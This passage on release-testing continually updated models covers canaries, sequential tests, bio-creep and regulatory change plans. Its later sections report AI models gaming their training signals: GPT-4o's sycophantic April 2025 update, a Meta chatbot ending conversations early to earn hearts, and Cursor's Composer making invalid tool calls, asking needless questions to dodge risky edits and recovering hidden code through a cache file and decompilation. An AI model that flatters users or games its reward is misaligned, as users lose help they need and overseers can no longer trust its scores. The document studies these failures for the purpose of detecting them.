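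Which saved state a reset restores can matter as much as when the reset happens. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) examined SAR, a method that resets when its average entropy falls below 0.2. In one test, SAR's accuracy dropped to 13.9% without triggering a reset. On a longer stream, SAR reset about 9,000 times per run, but each time it restored a state that had already deteriorated. A replacement detector, which checks whether the model still classifies a balanced set of stored examples correctly, triggered only three resets. SAR scored above 35.9% with this detector, compared with 28.6% for RDumb with eleven resets. RDumb normally uses a different learning rule, so timing may not explain the whole gap.

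Other studies disagree about whether resets help at all. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) reports that its method, PeTTA, beat resets when the same conditions kept returning, even when the resets coincided exactly with each change. But Sójka and colleagues measured only 13.4–13.7% for PeTTA on a CCC stream, below the unadapted model's 16.8%. Lim and colleagues measured 22.6% for PeTTA on CCC-Medium, where their unadapted model scored 16.9%.

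The results for a vision transformer on CCC-Hard also conflict. Lim and colleagues found that scheduled resets raised ROID's accuracy from 14.3% to 25.7%. In *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, resets lowered it from 24.0% to 23.5%, and Lim and colleagues' adaptive resets lowered it to 16.0%. Those runs used only 50,000 images each, which may be too few for ROID to collapse. If so, a reset would discard useful learning without preventing any damage.

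The same trade-off applies to language models. When Luo and colleagues let their smallest model learn from its own output over 128,000 tokens, its loss on human-written text rose by 3.01 nats relative to a version that discarded those updates. This means the probability it gave the correct next token was, on a geometric average, about a twentieth of the other version's. Resetting the updated parameters after every eight steps cut the increase to 0.175 nats, but kept only 44.1% of the benefit the model could gain from learning on real text.

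When Luo and colleagues replaced 21 of the 105 generated passages with fresh human-written ones, evenly spaced, only about 7% of the damage remained. Spacing the human-written passages evenly mattered more than adding more of them. With 33, about 6% of the damage remained if they were evenly spaced and about 60% if they came in bursts.

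## Testing an update before it serves users

Limiting how far an update can change a model restricts useful and harmful updates alike. To tell them apart, engineers can require each update to pass four kinds of test before full release. Progressive validation scores the model on new examples before it trains on them, and a regression suite tests it on stored examples. In a shadow run, the updated model receives live requests, but nobody uses its answers. In a canary release, it answers a small share of users' requests.

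### Progressive validation

Testing a model on examples it has already trained on makes it look better than it is. The spam filter, for example, classified the parcel message correctly once it had trained on three copies of it. Progressive validation avoids this problem by recording the model's prediction for each example before training on it. Every example can then be used for both testing and training, so engineers don't have to hold any back.

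*Conditional Probability Tree Estimation Analysis and Algorithms* (2009) used this method for a model that had to keep learning because new labels kept appearing. On a collection of Reuters news stories, the model's progressive score was close to its loss on a separate test set.

Late labels delay the score. *ActDroid* (2024), a framework for detecting Android malware, tests the current model on each app as it arrives but trains on the app only when its label comes. Labels in its dataset took 40 days to arrive on average. The spam filter's delay is much shorter, but when the report on the 09:01 message arrives, the score is still for a version eight updates old.

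Progressive validation is therefore better at judging a way of learning than a single update. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) analyses it as a running sum:

Ξ(n) = Σ ℓ(f(i), X(i+1)), summed over i = 1 to n

Here f(i) is the model after i examples, X(i+1) is the next example and ℓ is the loss. Each version of the model contributes only one term to the sum. Under conditions that include independent examples, the probability that the sum identifies the better of two learning procedures approaches 1 as n grows. An engineer could use the sum to choose between two learning rates, but it does not yet include a score for the candidate that finished training at 09:45.

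The choice of test messages can also skew the result. On messages that users corrected, almost any later version looks like an improvement, because the filter got all of them wrong the first time. When the watch seller files 50 of the 57 corrections in an interval, the version that learns most from him gets the best score. A fair score needs correct labels on randomly chosen messages. Otherwise the test rewards the same errors as the training, which is how a flattering version of OpenAI's GPT-4o passed its tests in 2025.

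### A fixed regression suite

A regression suite is a stored set of examples with known answers. For the spam filter, it might contain order confirmations, the clinic's reminders, bank alerts and known scams. It runs in seconds and needs no new labels, so it can check all 288 candidate updates each day.

If a candidate correctly classifies all of 1,000 delivery notices drawn at random from last month's mail, an engineer can be 95% confident that its error rate on such notices is below 0.3%. That bound doesn't apply to a fraud that began this morning. Once fraudsters copy the courier's notice, some stored answers become outdated, and the suite rejects candidates that have learned about the fraud. Somebody then has to decide whether the model or the suite is wrong. A suite also becomes less useful if engineers keep adjusting the training until a candidate passes, because the stored examples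 then act as training data.

A suite can also miss faults outside the model. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) report that some slowdowns in ordinary software at Netflix appear only under real load. They add that a test environment that fully reproduces the live one is difficult and perhaps impossible to maintain. If the spam filter's suite stores features that the pipeline computed last month, it will not detect that a software release has since renamed the address-book field.

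### Shadow runs and canaries

*Continuous deployment*, a checklist from Amazon Web Services, describes a shadow run in which both models receive the traffic but users get only the existing model's answers. Engineers compare the two and then promote the new model by hand. If a new spam filter is missing its address-book feature, engineers can see the problem at once because it sends far more mail from friends to the junk folder than the existing filter does. They can also spot crashes and slow answers immediately.

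A shadow run can't show how users would react. If the candidate would send the clinic's reminders to the junk folder, patients don't notice, because the serving model still delivers them. If it would let through a fraudulent message that the serving model blocks, nobody reports it. The only sign of either error is that the two models disagree, and a reviewer has to decide which one is right.

In a canary, the candidate's answers are used on live traffic, so users can complain about its mistakes. With 1% of traffic, it handles 10,000 messages a day. If its error rate is 4% instead of 2%, it makes 200 extra mistakes a day, compared with 20,000 if it served everyone. The small share also makes problems that affect few people harder to detect. For example, only about two of a clinic's 200 daily reminders would go through the canary. Spammers may not adapt to the new model until it handles most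 of the mail.

Engineers usually assign whole mailboxes or devices to the canary rather than single messages, because a mistake can affect how a user treats later mail. But messages in the same mailbox resemble one another, so their errors can be correlated. If each mailbox supplies 50 messages and the correlation is 0.01, the test needs about 1.5 times as many messages as it would if the errors were independent.

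### How many labels a test needs

To compare two error rates p₁ and p₂ in groups of equal size, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

labelled messages. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the power of the test) of detecting a real difference of this size. The squared difference in the denominator makes small changes expensive. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of messages.

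| Error rate rises from 2% to | Labelled messages in each group | Time on a 1% canary |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1% | 315,000 | 32 days |
| 2.2% | 81,000 | 8 days |
| 2.5% | 13,800 | 33 hours |
| 4% | 1,140 | 2.7 hours |
| 10% | 134 | 19 minutes |

A canary therefore reveals a badly broken update within hours, plus the label delay. A rise in the error rate from 2% to 2.2%, which would mean 2,000 extra mistakes a day, takes eight days to detect. The filter makes about 2,300 more updates in that time. Comparing the canary with all the remaining traffic instead of an equal group would cut the wait to just over four days.

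These times also assume that every message gets a correct label. If engineers count only user reports and users correct one mistake in ten, the visible error rate rises only from 0.2% to 0.22%, and the canary must run for about 82 days. Even then, a candidate that moves mistakes from the inbox to the junk folder, where users seldom look, will appear to have improved.

A shadow run needs far fewer labels because, as in the comparison with a frozen copy, reviewers read only the disagreements. Suppose the two models disagree on 1% of the mail, and the serving model is right on 0.6% of all messages and the candidate on 0.4%. The candidate's error rate is again 0.2 percentage points higher. Detecting this difference with the same power takes about 19,600 messages, or half an hour of mail, and reviewers read only the 196 disagreements. A team that can label 500 messages a day could test two candidates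 a day this way.

The filter produces 288. Even if every message belonged to some canary and had a correct label, a day's mail would fill only 12 groups of 81,000, enough for one control group and 11 candidates. Such a system can't detect small losses in each update before release. It has to give something up:

- It can test many updates together. Reviewers judge one candidate a day, and the filter responds to new fraud a day late.
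- It can accept weaker evidence. A half-hour canary covers about 208 messages, enough to detect a rise to about 8%.
- It can release updates and look for harm afterwards, as Ekko, a system for recommendation models, does by skipping prior validation.

A spam filter that updates every five minutes could combine these approaches. Each update would have to pass the regression suite and an automatic check for sudden changes. Reviewers would also examine one candidate each night, and it would become the new anchor for the parameters only if they approved it.

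### Checking a test before it ends

Engineers running an eight-day canary will want to check the results before the eighth day, but each check with an ordinary statistical test adds another chance of a false alarm. If the two models are equally good, a single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With ten evenly spaced tests as the data accumulate, the chance is about 19%, and with 100 it is about 37%. Lindon and colleagues saw developers at Netflix repeatedly apply tests designed for a single use, and they warn that the false alarms can send people looking for faults that don't exist.

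Waiting until the planned end of a test keeps the statistics valid but harms users if the candidate is seriously broken. A sequential test can be stopped early because it keeps the chance of a false alarm below a fixed limit, however often someone checks the results.

In a simple version of the test for the spam filter, the canary and a control group handle equal numbers of messages. If the models are equally good, the next mistake is equally likely to come from either group. If the candidate's error rate is 2.2% and the control's is 2%, the next mistake has a 52.4% chance of coming from the candidate. The test starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1.048 (0.524/0.5) after each mistake by the candidate and by 0.952 (0.476/0.5) after each mistake by the control.

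When the models are equally good, the two multipliers average 1, so the expected score after the next mistake equals the current score. By Ville's inequality, a positive score that starts at 1 and has this property has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Engineers can therefore check the score after every mistake, stop the canary when it reaches 20, and still have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

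At an error rate of 2.2%, the score takes an average of about 63,000 messages in each group to reach 20. At 4%, it takes about 3,400 messages, or eight hours. Drift that affects both groups equally does not bias the test. If a new campaign raises both models' error rates from 2% to 3%, each mistake is still equally likely to come from either group.

The 5% limit applies to each canary separately, so 288 tests a day on harmless candidates could still produce about 14 false alarms.

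Netflix uses a more general sequential test. An average can hide a problem, as Lindon and colleagues show with the delay between pressing play and the start of a film. An update might leave the average unchanged but give a few viewers with slow connections much longer waits. Their test therefore compares the whole distribution of delays in the two groups. It draws a band around each measured distribution function, with half-width

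ε(n) = 0.85 · √((ln ln(en) + 0.8 · ln(1612/α)) / n)

where n is the number of measurements, e is the base of natural logarithms and α is the permitted chance of error. The band contains the true distribution at every n simultaneously with probability at least 1 − α. The test declares a difference when the bands of the two groups separate, with α divided between them. It accepts the candidate when any remaining difference is almost certainly smaller than a tolerance the developer chose. Without this second rule, a test of a harmless update could run forever.

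A confidence band that stays valid whenever the results are checked needs more data to reach the same width as a band valid for only one look. With 10,000 measurements and α = 0.05, the half-widths are 0.028 and 0.014, respectively. Halving the width takes about four times as many measurements.

In one canary, the test detected longer delays after about 65 seconds. In another, a bug stopped playback on several devices, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. Lindon and colleagues estimate that their older method would have taken 30 minutes or more. They chose both cases, and Netflix had plenty of traffic and measurements that arrived almost immediately. A spam filter can measure speed, crashes and the share of mail sent to junk just as quickly, but it has to wait for labels to measure mistakes. The Netflix formula also suits delays better than rare errors. Distinguishing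 a 2% error rate from 2.2% would take more than 8 million messages in each group, because the formula doesn't account for how little a low error rate varies from sample to sample.

A canary can reach a result sooner with regression adjustment, which uses other measurements to explain part of the random variation. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) combined this adjustment with a sequential test, which clearly reduced the time to a result in data from a streaming canary.

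### Small losses that add up

Suppose a gate accepts any candidate whose error rate is at most 0.2 percentage points above the serving model's, because smaller differences take too long to measure. Twenty candidates in a row could each raise the filter's error rate by 0.1 points and still pass, even if the gate measured error rates perfectly. The error rate would then go from 2% to 4%, which would take 100 minutes at one update every five minutes.

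The gate fails because its standard gets worse with every approval. If it also compared each candidate with a fixed version from the start of the day, the third candidate would be 0.3 points worse and would be rejected. The total loss is also much easier to detect than its parts, because comparing the first and last versions requires only 1,140 messages in each group, while comparing neighbouring versions requires 315,000.

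Medical statisticians call this gradual decline bio-creep. It can occur when each new drug only has to be not much worse than the previous one. Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated it for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019). Each new version could lose up to 5 percentage points of sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) if it improved on the other measure. In one simulation, each proposed version gained a little on one measure and lost twice as much on the other, and the measure that improved switched with each version. In another, versions first improved and then alternately declined and recovered.

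| A new version must be acceptable compared with | Final sensitivity, steady decline | Final sensitivity, decline and recovery |
|---|---|---|
| The last approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| The first version only | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| Every approved version | 0.778 | 0.799 |
| No new versions allowed | 0.788 | 0.697 |

Comparing each update only with the last approved version allowed the steady decline. Using only the first version for comparison prevented it, but allowed later gains to be lost when that first version was poor. Comparing with every approved version prevented both problems but slowed improvement. When every proposed update was a large advance, average sensitivity over the run was 0.753 under this rule and 0.771 when a new version only had to match the last approved one.

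The strict rule limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 within a moving window of 15 rounds. Keeping the same limit over an unlimited period would make the rule very slow to approve anything. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

A frozen reference model goes out of date. If changes in spam have raised the old filter's error rate to 5%, a candidate at 4% looks like an improvement even when the serving model is at 2%. The gate therefore also needs to compare candidates with the serving model. Drift can make the strict rule fail too. In a simulation where the ranking of the versions kept changing, bad versions temporarily looked better and were approved. Final sensitivity was 0.633, compared with 0.773 for a model that never changed.

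### Lower bounds and loss budgets

A gate can require evidence that a candidate is good enough, instead of approving it whenever a test detects no harm. This matters when data are scarce, because a small test can rarely detect harm.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, apply this to policies, the rules by which a reinforcement learning system chooses actions. Let ρ(π) be the average reward of policy π, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The user chooses a minimum performance ρ₋ and a tolerated probability of error δ. From recorded data, the method computes L(π), a lower bound that lies below ρ(π) with probability at least 1 − δ. It releases a candidate policy π_c only if

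L(π_c) ≥ ρ₋

and otherwise keeps the old policy. The chance that one run releases a policy whose true performance is below ρ₋ is then at most δ. If ρ₋ stays fixed at the performance of the original policy, small losses can't lower the standard.

The recorded data come from the old policy, so the method reweights them. Suppose the old policy sends a certain kind of borderline message to the junk folder 10% of the time, chosen at random, and the candidate would do so 50% of the time. Each recorded junk decision then counts 0.5/0.1 = 5 times, and each inbox decision counts 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, times. If the old policy never sent such messages to junk, the records contain no evidence about what would happen if the candidate did. In tasks with many steps, the weights multiply, and a few records with very large weights can dominate the estimate.

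Thomas and colleagues use a fifth of the data to choose one candidate policy and the rest to test it. If they tested two policies on the same data and released any that passed, the chance of error could be as high as 2δ, where δ is the chance allowed for a single test. In a standard simulation where a car must build up momentum to climb a hill, the method found an improved policy from 900 recorded attempts using the strictest bound. With approximate bounds it needed fewer attempts, as few as 50 in some experiments. Bad policies passed in fewer than 0.6% of cases on the car task and never on the other two tasks, although the test was set to allow 5%.

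The limit δ applies to one update at a time. The paper bounded the chance of at least one bad policy in k updates at min{1, 2δ}, which *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected to min{1, kδ}. At δ = 0.05, the corrected bound reaches 1 after 20 updates, which the spam filter makes in 100 minutes, and then guarantees nothing. Setting δ to 0.05/288 would keep the total risk across the filter's 288 daily updates to at most 5%. Each test would need only about 2.5 times as much data, because the main term of the strict bound depends on the logarithm of 1/δ.

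The proof by Thomas and colleagues requires test data that did not influence the choice of candidate, and such data is hard to find. In practice, they recommend reusing old test data because they expect the resulting bias to be small, but the proof doesn't cover this reuse.

*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) replaces the fixed minimum with the current policy's estimated performance. A new driving policy takes over only if the lower bound on its estimated performance is higher than that estimate. This test is stricter than one that tolerates small losses, but it treats the current policy's estimate as exact. If that estimate happens to be too low, a worse policy can pass, and the next candidate then has a lower standard to meet.

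Conservative bandits control the total cost of trying candidates. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options and sees the reward only of the one it chose. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, designate one option as the default and require that, with high probability,

Σ μ(I(s)) ≥ (1 − α) · μ₀ · t, summed over s = 1 to t, for every t

Here I(s) is the option chosen in round s, μ(I(s)) is its expected reward, μ₀ is the default's expected reward, and α is the fraction of the default's total reward that the learner may lose. The difference between the two sides is a budget that grows when the learner uses the default and shrinks when it tries an option with an expected reward below (1 − α)μ₀.

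Suppose the spam filter's default is an old version that is right on 98% of messages, and α is 0.001. Each message the old version handles adds 0.00098 to the budget, and each message handled by a candidate that is right on 96% subtracts 0.019. The old version must therefore handle about 19 messages for every one the candidate handles, so the candidate could serve just under 5% of the mail. Engineers can use this calculation to choose the size of a canary.

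The learner doesn't know the candidate's accuracy in advance, so the algorithm, Conservative UCB, checks the budget against the worst case. It picks the option with the highest plausible reward, computes a lower bound on the budget if it used that option, and uses the default instead if the bound is negative. In this example, the lowest plausible accuracy of an untried candidate is zero, so the first trial can't happen until the thousandth message. As results arrive, the bound moves closer to the actual budget.

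Unused budget carries over indefinitely, so after 30 days on the old version it reaches 29,400 correct answers. The inequality would then permit a full day at 95% accuracy, with 50,000 mistakes instead of 20,000. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter condition, which requires the expected reward in every round to be at least (1 − α) times the default's.

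Drift weakens all these guarantees. Thomas and colleagues assume that the process generating the data doesn't change, and warn that their guarantees are otherwise only approximate. A policy tested on mail from a big sale may fall below ρ₋ when the sale ends. The guarantee for Conservative UCB depends on average rewards staying fixed. If a candidate was right on 98.5% of 100,000 messages and its accuracy then falls to 90%, its overall average is still 97.7% after 10,000 more, which hides most of the drop. The stricter condition from 2026 also depends on a fixed relation between actions and rewards. Wu and colleagues offer an algorithm for rewards that change arbitrarily, but it gives up more reward to stay within the budget.

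*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) allows for limited drift. In its simplest form, it assumes that no model's expected loss rises by more than V from one round to the next. If V is 0.1 percentage points a day, a model with a 2% error rate today has at most a 2.1% error rate tomorrow. The method lets the system abstain from answering and counts each abstention as a fixed loss δ. It learns how readily to approve updates by giving more weight to approval strategies that have done well, and its average loss stays below δ + ε, where ε is a margin chosen beforehand.

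That guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a system that always abstained would also satisfy it. In the experiments, the method abstained more when performance dropped often and approved good updates quickly when conditions were stable. The method needs a correctly labelled random sample in every round. A mail provider would also have to decide what abstaining means, perhaps delivering a message with a warning, and how much harm that does.

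### Change plans agreed in advance

Regulators face the same problem when they approve a product that will later change. A column in Mint points out that an evaluation before release describes a continually learning model only as it was on the day of the test. Repeating the whole approval for every update would make frequent updates impossible. The United States and the European Union let a company describe future changes at the start and then make them without a new approval each time.

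The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) historically approved only "locked" medical algorithms, which could not change after approval. In 2019 it proposed approving a list of expected changes together with a procedure for checking them. The current version is the predetermined change control plan, which contains the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). A manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new marketing application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Some modifications still require a new submission.

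The FDA published draft guidance on predetermined change control plans in April 2023 and a final version on 4 December 2024 (King & Spalding, *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*, 2024). It issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, on 18 August 2025. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's statement that guidance documents do not create legally enforceable responsibilities.

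One of Feng and colleagues' examples is ContaCT, software that checks brain scans for blocked arteries. Its original version had a sensitivity of 87%. A plan might let the manufacturer retrain it every three months and release a new version only if the 95% lower confidence bound on sensitivity is above 85%. If the new version's true sensitivity were still 87%, the test would need about 1,900 new scans with confirmed blockages to have an 80% chance of passing. The 85% threshold is fixed, so it would stay the same even if twenty updates each reduced sensitivity slightly.

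The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a similar rule for high-risk systems, which include many used in recruitment and credit scoring but not spam filters. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

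Article 15(4) requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Providers must also take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. If this rule applied to the spam filter, the provider would need to fix the problem with the clinic's reminders, for example by having reviewers check a random sample of junk mail.

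These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

Article 43(4) sets no numerical limit on how much a series of planned changes may alter a system. A provider that produces 288 versions of a model a day can't describe each one in advance, but it can specify what data the model may learn from, how far it may differ from the assessed version, and the lowest acceptable accuracy on a fixed set of cases.

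## When the test shares the errors of the training signal

A candidate can pass a statistically sound test and still be worse, because the test measures the wrong thing. This easily happens when user reactions supply both the reward that training tries to raise and the score that decides on release. The approval an answer receives can be written as

A = Q + E

where Q is the answer's real quality and E is the error in using approval to measure it. Suppose flattery lowers Q by 0.1 and raises E by 0.3. Approval then rises by 0.2, so training makes the model more flattering. A test that measures approval among new users finds the same gain of 0.2 and favours release. A larger canary measures the 0.2 more precisely, but E is still part of it. Nobody has to cast malicious votes for this to happen, because the ordinary habits of honest users are enough.

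### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through review.

OpenAI updated GPT-4o through separate releases, not online learning. It had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, and staff evaluated each candidate before launch. To produce an update, OpenAI first trains a model on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

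Adding a new signal can change which answer scores highest even if the old signals stay the same. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, and the votes score the flattering answer 0.5 higher. If the votes have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer scores higher overall when w exceeds about 0.29. In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI similarly believes that the changes in the update together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own, so the report doesn't establish how much of the sycophancy came from the votes.

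The candidate did well on OpenAI's stored test questions and in a small A/B test, which compares a canary with a control group on the old version. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. OpenAI therefore used the votes in both training and testing, and the other two measures also reflect what users like at the time. OpenAI later admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", in a statement Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

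The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it, and its safety tests dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers, and it launched the model because users in the A/B test had liked it.

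The release and its reversal took less than a week:

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began the rollout and completed it the next day.
- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, which reduced much of the harm quickly.
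- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI started a full rollback to the previous version. This took about 24 hours, because it wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version back first and paying users later on 29 April, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. A tester could ask the model the same question twice, with the user stating opposite opinions, and count how often the model agrees with both. OpenAI also said it would block launches over bad behaviour even when A/B results look good, and that it might let volunteers try some models early. If the volunteers only vote, OpenAI will repeat the original mistake. Their written comments could be more useful.

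### How far approval can mislead

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on a million examples to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's replies would get a heart emoji from users. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets one. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average score for replies to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which real users gave hearts. The Meta researchers concluded that the model could help decide which versions to release, alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety.

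However, none of those ten versions had trained directly on hearts. The correlation therefore shows how well the predictor works on ordinary updates, and may not hold for updates optimised against the predictor. Han and colleagues then used the predictor as a reward signal at three weights.

| Weight of predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
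| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The chatbot learned to end conversations early. The version trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

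Users did give more hearts, as predicted. Each version answered at least a million prompts, and a rise from roughly 1,000 hearts to 1,280 is far too large to be chance. A gate that counted only hearts would have picked the version with the lowest helpfulness score. A second model, trained on expert annotators' judgments, revealed the loss by scoring helpfulness separately.

Thumbs-up votes have similar faults. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the model behind its social chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users tended to skip the vote when the model asked a clarifying question and to give it at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. A model trained to predict these votes therefore gave higher scores to long answers than to clarifying questions, and it rewarded sycophancy. Meta did not use the votes as a direct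 reward in reinforcement learning, only as an additional score when choosing examples for an earlier stage of training.

### A second judge

One of Meta's updates shows how a second measurement can expose errors that a test shares with the training signal. Nie and colleagues trained reward models to predict which of two replies annotators would find more engaging. Before a release, they calculated the candidate's win rate, the share of prompts on which a reward model scored its reply above the old version's. Successful versions usually won 50–65% of the time on prompts from users. Version 12 won 70.7% of the time on those prompts, but only 43.7% on prompts from internal testers.

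Meta then ran a seven-day A/B test. Version 12 barely changed the number of days people used the chatbot (+0.05%), and use among active users fell by 2.9%. The previous version had raised these measures by 4.47% and 18.2%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed version 12 towards replies that the reward model could not judge reliably. They now treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning, aim for a win rate of about 60% and try to keep it below 65%.

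Versions 13 to 15 improved engagement again, but this is weak evidence for the 65% limit because only one of eight releases failed and Meta made other changes at the same time. Version 12 had also used many more emojis, so the team changed its instructions to annotators and its training data to reduce them. A separate experiment removed emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, but the average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps because the model copied the style of earlier turns in the conversation.

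The A/B test revealed the error because it measured what people did rather than what the reward model predicted. But usage is also only a proxy for quality. If people enjoy flattery and use a flattering model more, a version like the April GPT-4o could pass this test too.

A judge also needs regular updates. One of Meta's reward models, trained on data up to September 2024, chose the annotators' preferred reply 72.5% of the time on September's data but 57.2% on October's, where guessing would score 50%. Retraining with October's data raised accuracy on that month to 72.1%. Unreliable labels can hide a judge's improvement. When each pair of replies was labeled by one randomly chosen annotator, a trained reward model and an untrained one both scored 59.0%. On pairs where three annotators agreed, training raised accuracy from 66.8% to 70.9%.

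### Cursor's training on live use

GPT-4o's updates were months apart on average. Cursor, which makes a code editor with an AI assistant, has described a much faster cycle for its coding model, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report that Cursor could release a new version as often as every five hours. This is much closer to online learning, although each batch is large:

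1. The editor records how users respond to the current version, over billions of tokens of text and code.
2. Cursor's software turns these responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all of the model's parameters.
4. The candidate runs through a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to check for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys it and starts again.

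Because the cycle is short, the data come from the version being trained, or one close to it. Jackson and colleagues say that older data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Meta also found a benefit in one of its A/B tests, where training on prompts from the latest version's conversations produced 10.6% more use among active users than training on older prompts.

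Cursor reports that in A/B tests of Composer 1.5, edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Its post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two results also measure how users responded, which is the kind of evidence the reward is based on.

Composer learned two ways to exploit that reward. The first involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, so Composer was penalised for failing a hard task but not for making an invalid call. It therefore learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and penalising them.

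The second exploit was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward made it stop asking, and the share of responses with edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function, though the post doesn't explain how.

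A model can also score better on Cursor's first A/B measure by avoiding risky edits. Suppose 60 of 100 tasks are easy and 95% of edits to them survive, while 40 are risky and only half of those edits survive. If a model always edits, 77% of its edits survive. If it asks a question instead on half of the risky tasks, it makes 80 edits, of which 84% survive. The survival rate rises by seven percentage points, but users get ten fewer surviving edits. The post contains no evidence that this produced the published gain, but an engineer would also need the editing rate to rule it out.

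Jackson and colleagues argue that exploits are easier to catch when a model trains on live use than in a simulation. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users notice that their work isn't getting done, so each exploit becomes, in effect, a bug report. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. That is true by definition, but both exploits arose because the reward did not capture what users wanted.

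Their examples support only part of the argument. Users whose tasks failed after a broken tool call could see the failure, but the data pipeline discarded the evidence. Cursor says it found the needless questions through monitoring rather than complaints. Live users can expose an exploit if they dislike it, notice it soon and react in a way the system records. They are less likely to expose flattery, which many of them enjoy, or a security flaw that goes unnoticed in their code for a year. Jackson and colleagues also expect feedback to become less frequent as the model takes on longer tasks, although each user response should give more information about the finished work.

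It is unclear how widely Cursor uses the five-hour cycle. In April 2026, a user blamed it for sudden changes in the quality of Composer 2. A reply apparently from Cursor's support staff, in the forum thread *Extreme fluctuations in Composer 2 performance* (2026), said that Composer 2 was static and did not retrain every five hours. It attributed the trouble to a software bug, empty responses, a usage limit and a very long conversation. The reply doesn't contradict the A/B results, which concerned Composer 1.5.

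Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes further exploits, this time in artificial training tasks. Composer had to rebuild features that were missing from a program. In one case it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a programming interface. Cursor found these exploits with AI monitoring tools, so developers can also catch a model cheating without relying on live users.

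### Correcting for a biased evaluator

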